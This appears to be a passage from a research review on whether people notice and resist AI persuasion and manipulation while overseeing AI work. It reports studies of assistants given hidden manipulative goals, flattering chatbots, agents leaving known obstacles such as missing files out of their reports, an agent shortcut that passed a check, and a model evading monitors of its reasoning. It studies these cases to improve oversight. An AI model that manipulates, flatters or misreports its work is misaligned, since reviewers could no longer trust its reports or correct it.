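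The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An overseer could likewise limit how much an AI may write in defence of its work, though this would also cut useful explanation.

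Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections, but it does little to protect a reviewer who has to approve an AI agent's work in the next ten minutes.

Both sets of experiments measured people's opinions, not how well they check an AI's work. Someone whose support for a policy rises by ten points may have heard good reasons for it, and may still be able to spot a mistake in a spreadsheet.

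### Do people notice?

In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People do not seem to have learned much about the claims' accuracy from the conversation alone. But nobody had asked them to check the claims, and an overseer with time and sources might do better.

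In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3 percent with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent). In decisions about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent.

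Only 13.2 percent of people who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. With a third version, which also had a list of psychological tactics, 28.9 percent mentioned such signs, though it did not lead more people to harmful options. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so other participants may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, 86.8 percent of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant called it helpful.

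*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined this question in a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest. When a search engine placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot actively promoted them.

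Only 22.3 percent of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. About 80 percent of the books that this group named as promoted were sponsored, which suggests that people mostly missed the steering because they never became suspicious. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 14.6 percent noticed bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7 percent. A system may therefore have to persuade less forcefully to avoid being noticed.

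Google DeepMind ran a larger test of manipulation on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a particular investment fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. A comparison group read cards that favoured the same side. The table covers people who initially opposed the side the AI or the cards promoted.

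| Share who switched sides | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the AI to manipulate participants had a clear effect on switching only for health supplements. In the policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. But participants' average rating of how balanced the AI had been fell only from 3.70 to 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5.

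They may have resisted some of the cruder tactics anyway. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have used these tactics when someone was already resisting persuasion.

### Labels and advance training

The simplest label that might make people more suspicious says that a message was written by AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 points on average. The labels had no significant effect on persuasion, even though 94.6 percent of the people who saw one believed it.

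Other results are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI than when they were labelled as written by a person, especially an expert. But it is not obvious that such a label should reduce persuasion, since it doesn't reveal what the argument is meant to achieve, and being written by a machine doesn't make a good argument worse.

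Salvi and colleagues tested a more relevant label. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of those who got no warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to a slight increase. The warned shoppers may also have seen no reason to avoid the sponsored books, since a book can be both sponsored and good.

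Training people in advance goes further than a label. According to inoculation theory, people resist a manipulative tactic better if they have already met a weakened form of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes training people this way to resist AI influence. Its evidence comes from misinformation research, including short videos that about 5.4 million YouTube users saw before other videos, and a game in which players write misleading content. A conversation is harder to prepare for than a video, because the AI can adapt its argument to the person and mix manipulation with good advice.

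### Warnings during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared advance training with live warnings. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 messages, and participants had to make a choice after each of those ten. For example, it warmly praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than another, which it described in a single flat sentence.

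Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For two other groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic. One of those groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Each group had 30 people.

| Help | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
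|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best. But groups of 30 are too small to rank the methods with confidence, and the two briefings may well have helped too.

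Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages. Flagging was optional, so some may have noticed a tactic without flagging it. Participants given the dismissable warning resisted more, but they didn't flag noticeably more messages or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. People may therefore not need to identify what the AI is doing in order to resist it, and a well-timed warning might be enough to make them look at the hotel reviews.

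A warning might also make people wary of everything. In the group that could dismiss warnings, nearly a third of the warnings came after messages that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so we cannot tell from them whether people also turned down good advice after a false alarm.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of a warning. In the study, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. For example, when someone asked about managing money, the AI might nudge them towards risky decisions. From the AI's third reply onwards, about half of the participants saw warning tags on manipulative messages. Clicking a tag showed the suspect words, the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. The beliefs of people shown the tags moved 3.3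 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points for people without warnings.

The warnings worked much better than the "Sponsored" label, perhaps because they explained how each message worked and what the AI stood to gain. But the researchers made the AI choose its tactic before writing each reply and based the warnings on that plan, which a real overseer would not have. They had first tried using another AI model to detect tactics from the conversation alone, but it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance would predict. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. The detector in *AI Watchdog* did better, matching the script about 80 percent of the time, but it was looking for five tactics deliberately written into that script.

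Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment talked to a manipulative AI. People who saw warnings rated it as less ethical, reliable and capable, which was reasonable in this case. But the experiment had no honest AI for comparison, so it can't show whether the warnings helped people tell a manipulative AI from an honest one or just made them less trusting of both.

Even with the warnings on screen, 40.5 percent of participants' messages showed no resistance. When participants pushed back, they mostly disputed the AI's claims or asked it for something more specific or balanced. Fewer than one message in 20 challenged the AI's motives. This is fairly encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer who asks for evidence is more likely to find a fault than one who accuses the AI of manipulation.

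### Do people want to resist?

A warning may do little if people prefer the AI that is steering them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people got advice about conflicts with others from either a flattering AI or one that agreed with them less. Those who used the flattering AI became less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggests that one reason they became less willing to repair the conflict is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission they may not have noticed.

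A similar pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the AI might be disempowering people. Examples included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them and writing personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The study was observational, so people who came looking for agreement may have been pleased to get it. The researchers also did not see what happened to users afterwards.

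People may even accept influence they notice and dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help, and another 11,091 people read the paragraphs and judged the writers. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of the changes.

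This can be rational, since a writer might accept a slightly exaggerated opinion in return for a better paragraph. But customers may like a product less if the company removes unwanted steering. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions that people objected to, users accepted the resulting text less often.

Liking an AI may also make people less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct the errors if they viewed AI favourably or if correcting them took extra effort. The first finding supports the claim that contented people check less, which the research on contented drivers did not test. However, participants already held these attitudes before the experiment, so some other difference between them might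 explain the result. The second finding suggests that even a sceptical reviewer will correct fewer errors when each correction takes five clicks instead of one.

### An experiment with planted faults

That annotation task measured checking directly, but the other studies in this section mostly measured what people believed, chose or liked. The experiments on raters misled during model training also measured checking, but the work people judged changed along with the AI's persuasiveness. To isolate the effect of influence, researchers would need to keep the faults in the work the same and change only how the AI treats the person looking for them.

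Suppose researchers hire experienced bookkeepers to review 40 expense claims that an AI assistant has processed. Ten contain planted errors, such as a hotel bill that the assistant counted twice. Every reviewer gets the same claims and receipts, can ask the assistant questions and earns money for each correct decision. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, get a neutral assistant. The other half get one instructed to win approval for its work by praising them, sounding certain and suggesting that they are falling behind. Half of each group also gets live warnings. A fifth group should work without an assistant, because even a neutral one can mislead people, as it sometimes seems to have done in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

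The design can separate the three ways of failing:

- To measure noticing, the researchers ask reviewers afterwards what they think the assistant was trying to achieve. The answers from the neutral group show how often people suspect an innocent system.
- To measure resistance, they compare how many planted errors each group finds.
- To measure whether people want to resist, they let reviewers try both assistants and choose one for another paid round.

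Counting only the errors that people find would make indiscriminate suspicion look like skill, since a reviewer who rejects all 40 claims finds all ten errors. Suppose that reviewers without warnings catch five of the ten errors and wrongly reject three of the 30 sound claims. With warnings, they catch seven but wrongly reject nine. Psychologists measure how well people tell two things apart with

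d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound claims rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Without warnings, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. With warnings, it is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. The warned reviewers found more errors but had become worse at telling good claims from bad ones.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If the share of errors caught varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, then an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the two assistants requires about

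2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 10² ≈ 76

reviewers in each group. Testing whether warnings close the whole gap takes twice as many, or roughly 600 people across the four groups with an assistant. Salvi and colleagues recruited more than three times that number, though e-book readers are easier to find than bookkeepers.

The researchers should repeat the task over several weeks with new claims. A single session would miss any trust that builds slowly, and it would favour the AI because reviewers would have no time to learn how the AI behaves. If steered people gradually stop checking, the gap between the two assistants should widen, and reviewers should increasingly choose the one that flatters them. The gap should shrink if reviewers learn to recognise the steering, as many drivers and warehouse workers learned how their software behaved.

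The warnings should come from a detector that sees only the conversation, since a real reviewer would not have access to the AI's plan. If reviewers who get the warnings no longer miss more errors with the flattering assistant, and don't reject more correct work, a single well-equipped reviewer may be enough for work of this kind. If they still miss more errors after weeks of practice and warnings, a company should not rely on their approval alone, however confident they feel.

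## Do findings from drivers and warehouse workers apply to persuasive AI?

Most of the experiments on persuasive AI lasted minutes, whereas the research on drivers and warehouse workers covers years of work. But that research didn't involve people arguing with a chatbot. People with different views on oversight disagree about whether people notice steering and about how much the workplace evidence applies to AI. Pessimists cite the drivers who trusted an app that praised them, while optimists cite the drivers who kept ledgers. Both assume that a person overseeing a persuasive AI is in roughly the same position as a driver.

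The legal scholar Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), criticises research that treats human oversight as the same thing wherever it occurs. The same criticism would apply to anyone who used a finding about taxi drivers to draw conclusions about chatbots without examining how the two settings differ.

### What changes between an app and a chatbot

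Uber decided not to show drivers the passenger's fare, whereas a chatbot may have learned to flatter its raters without anyone at the developer intending it. A court can order a company to hand over its pricing rules, and a former employee can describe them, but there may be no document that describes what a model has learned. Learned steering is easier to test, though. A developer can put the same question to a model a thousand times and vary only who seems to be asking, while a driver cannot take the same trip twice at the same moment. Deliberate and learned steering are not fully separate, since OpenAI chose to train GPT-4o on users' ratings even though it did not want the model to flatter them.

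A bigger difference is that apps influence drivers mainly through pay and fear of dismissal, while a chatbot influences its users' beliefs. A driver under pressure still knows about the fault, but a reviewer has nothing to report if an AI has persuaded them that a bad calculation is sound. Evidence that workers notice faults under pressure is therefore weak evidence that people notice them under persuasion. But flattery doesn't threaten a reviewer's income, so a reviewer who sees through it can reject the work without penalty, unless an employer imposes one.

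Drivers also check their own pay, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong refund to a stranger loses nothing and may never hear about the mistake. This difference considerably weakens the optimistic case.

Reviewers can reject an AI's work, whereas drivers can only complain about a fare. That formal authority should help reviewers oversee AI, but Poland's job-centre advisers also had authority and seldom had the conditions to use it. Authority also creates an incentive to persuade the person who holds it. Uber gains little by convincing one driver that a fare is right, because the fare stands whatever the driver thinks. But an AI agent may need a reviewer's approval to finish its task, and training on approval favours whatever behaviour wins it.

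Forums will probably help chatbot users less than they helped drivers. Drivers parked side by side can compare offers, but two people who ask a chatbot about their marriages should get different answers, so neither can tell from the other's screen whether the advice is slanted. However, a conversation leaves a full transcript, which is a better record of steering than anything Binns and colleagues had for Uber's app. Privacy limits the use of these transcripts, because people are often most reluctant to let a stranger read the conversations most worth checking.

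Some jobs combine features of both settings, and they are more informative than the comparison in the abstract.

### Paid raters

Paid raters often work through platforms that assign their tasks, time their work and can remove them. The platform can therefore steer their behaviour, and so can the model whose answers they judge.

Goldenfein distinguishes three roles that the law gives a human overseer: final decision-maker, system operator and "supply chain input". Each role puts the overseer in a different relationship with the organisation that controls the system and distributes accountability differently. Raters seem closest to the supply chain input, because a developer buys their judgements in bulk and they have no say in what happens to the model. Goldenfein argues that rules requiring oversight also serve managers, who use them to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability.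 A developer could truthfully say that thousands of people had checked its model while leaving those people's pay and time limits to a contractor.

Those conditions could affect the ratings. If a platform pays $0.50 for each comparison of two answers, a rater who picks the better-sounding answer after two minutes earns $15 an hour. Spending another four minutes on each comparison to look up the facts would cut this to $5 an hour.

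Platforms can check raters' work, but a bad check makes things worse. Imagine one that compares each rater with three others who saw the same pair of answers, and drops anyone who agrees with the majority less than 80 percent of the time. On ordinary pairs, a careful rater agrees 90 percent of the time. But in a fifth of pairs one answer is flattering and wrong, and each of the other raters has a 70 percent chance of preferring it. The majority then prefers the wrong answer with probability

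0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%.

A careful rater who always chooses the right answer in these pairs agrees with the majority only 22 percent of the time there. Overall, that rater's agreement is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 22% ≈ 76%,

and the platform drops them. A rater who sees the fault but chooses the flattering answer anyway scores about 88 percent and keeps the job. Fear of dismissal would then make the model's training data worse, because raters whom the model did not fool would vote with those it did. If the platform instead mixed in pairs with a known right answer, the careful rater would be the one to stay.

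The numbers are invented, and the argument is an analogy with piece rates and deactivation. How much it matters depends on how platforms check their raters. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took more effort, which gives the argument some support. A developer could test the rest of it by randomly varying raters' pay and time limits and planting errors in the answers.

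### People who review AI agents

Agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks, so a reviewer has to judge how an agent worked as well as what it produced. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies.

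That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. With a different set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer. Similarly, a driver can check that a payment matches the offer without learning how the app set the offer.

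Uber withholds information from drivers, whereas a person reviewing an AI agent's work can have too much of it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivial question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge people need to use them well. A reviewer who cannot tell when to press the pause button has something close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

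Experts can sometimes find a quicker check. For a task about walking flies, the lab's lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can look plausible even when every label is attached to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this error when it moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

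These biologists were testing agents, so their job was to look for mistakes, and they had the expertise and time to do it. A busy user would presumably find fewer. The agent also was not trying to persuade anyone.

Steering is more likely to enter through the agent's report on its own work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they were more likely to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting their work, as Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

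Suppose an agent is adding up a year's invoices and cannot open the file for March. It uses an estimate and reports that the job is done, without mentioning the estimate. A reviewer who reads the report has no reason to check March. The closest workplace counterpart is the warehouse manager who edits the hours used to calculate their own throughput, since in both cases the record comes from whoever is under review. The manager presumably knows why they made the edit. The agent might have left out the estimate because it learned that doing so wins approval, or just because it tends to write tidy summaries, and the reviewer misses the gap either way.

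The software that runs an agent can log every file the agent fails to open. This log doesn't depend on what the agent reports, so it comes close to an independent record. A reviewer might also have another model read the agent's written reasoning, but this looks less dependable. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Three months of reviewing a chatbot

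*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The course's 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors didn't review most of them.

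The tutors found the work tedious, and one said it was "like a chore". They didn't know whether their comments changed anything. For two months the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to judge their quality first. The researchers used them to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor realised they had seen something as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another.

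Practice did not obviously help the tutors. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed a growing sense of mastery. Drivers and pickers seem to learn more from experience, perhaps because a driver who guesses right about the app earns more that day. The tutors got no such feedback. After the researchers changed the interface and the assistant, seven of the eight reported more mastery, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make an overseer's comments affect the system's behaviour if nothing connects the two, or decide what the assistant ought to do.

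Like warehouse workers, the tutors found workarounds. They shared anonymised chats through private channels before the researchers added a page for sharing them, which suggests that people who oversee private conversations will discuss them with each other if they can. Faas and colleagues cite Cheon and Erickson's warehouse study when discussing such behaviour.

The tutors particularly liked a new filter that let them choose which conversations to review, for example by length. It made the job more bearable, but they could now all miss a fault that occurs mainly in short or boring conversations. The university could keep the filter but require, say, two of each tutor's five conversations to be chosen at random.

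An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), found a similar temptation. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. That left just under 15 seconds per answer, about as long as drivers in the early US studies had to accept a trip. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

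Some tutors valued the task because they learned from the assistant. Faas and colleagues worry that this could make tutors' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to be judging. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, similarly argues that reviewers lose their skill once an AI does the work that kept it sharp. The comparison with drivers doesn't hold here, because drivers still drive and see what a normal trip looks like on every shift, while a lawyer who only reviews an AI's contracts may gradually forget how to write one.

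The tutors were few, and their main job was teaching. Somebody who reviews conversations full-time might become better at it, or more bored.

### Reviewers under output targets

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

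The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
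|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment, but reviewers probably did not read twice as much code with the same care.

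As in the warehouse, checking did not count as output, so an hour spent reading a colleague's code added nothing to the reader's own total of merged pull requests. The review figures from He and colleagues had no comparison group, and some of the decline was due to company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers also did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. The volume of work, rather than persuasion, most likely explains the thinner reviews.

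Other companies show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes, and to 46 percent for other changes. Longer changes may explain part of the decline, because the rate halves when a reviewer leaves the same number of comments on twice as much code. Some of the other changes probably also contained undetected AI-written code.

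### What reversions can show

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise if reviewers were missing more faults. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since people would have had to undo a lot of obviously broken code. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer caught, or many of the old human reviews may never have caught much.

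But a reversion happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The share can therefore stay the same while quality falls. In this invented example, the code gets worse and people also become less likely to notice:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a fault | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
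| Faults that people notice and revert | 20 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Reversions as a share of changes | 2% | 2% |
| Faults left in the code | 30 | 160 |

He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that developers who had merged an AI-authored change were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the same place within two weeks. But counting bug fixes also misses bugs that nobody has noticed.

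To find out, the company could ask engineers with no output target to recheck a random sample of merged changes from before and after. About 430 from each period would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of faulty changes from 5 to 10 percent. Without this check, the flat reversion rate can't answer the question because, like a warehouse's low official injury rate, it depends on what people report as well as on what happens.

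### Which findings transfer

In the table, "direct evidence" means researchers observed the effect, or an important part of it, in AI systems or the people who oversee them. "Analogy" means the same mechanism could plausibly operate with AI, but the evidence comes from workplaces. "Nothing" means the workplace finding depends on a condition that the AI case lacks.

| Workplace finding | AI counterpart | Support for the transfer |
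|---|---|---|
| Output targets discourage careful checking | Developers who review AI-written code | Direct evidence from one company, without a comparison group |
| Pooled records reveal faults that individuals miss | Auditors who search many conversations | Direct evidence: Sharma and colleagues found rare harmful patterns in 1.5 million chats |
| Workers share what they learn about the system | Reviewers who compare private chats | Direct evidence that eight tutors did so, but not that it exposes steering |
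| Missing information hides errors | Agents that omit obstacles from their reports | Direct evidence of the omissions; analogy for their effect on reviewers |
| Contented drivers trust parts of the app they cannot see | Reviewers who check less because an AI flatters them | Mostly analogy, though people who already liked AI corrected fewer of its errors |
| Low pay per task and fear of removal discourage checking | Paid raters | Analogy |
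| Packers' departures from instructions helped improve the software | Developers who learn from reviewers' corrections | Analogy; the tutors' comments changed the assistant once, with no test of whether it improved |
| Workers keep quiet about faults they can exploit | Users who benefit from a chatbot's mistakes | Analogy |
| Drivers look for missing pay because the loss is theirs | Reviewers who lose nothing by approving a fault | Nothing |
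| Couriers who strike together can get a meeting with managers | Chatbot users who do not know one another | Nothing |
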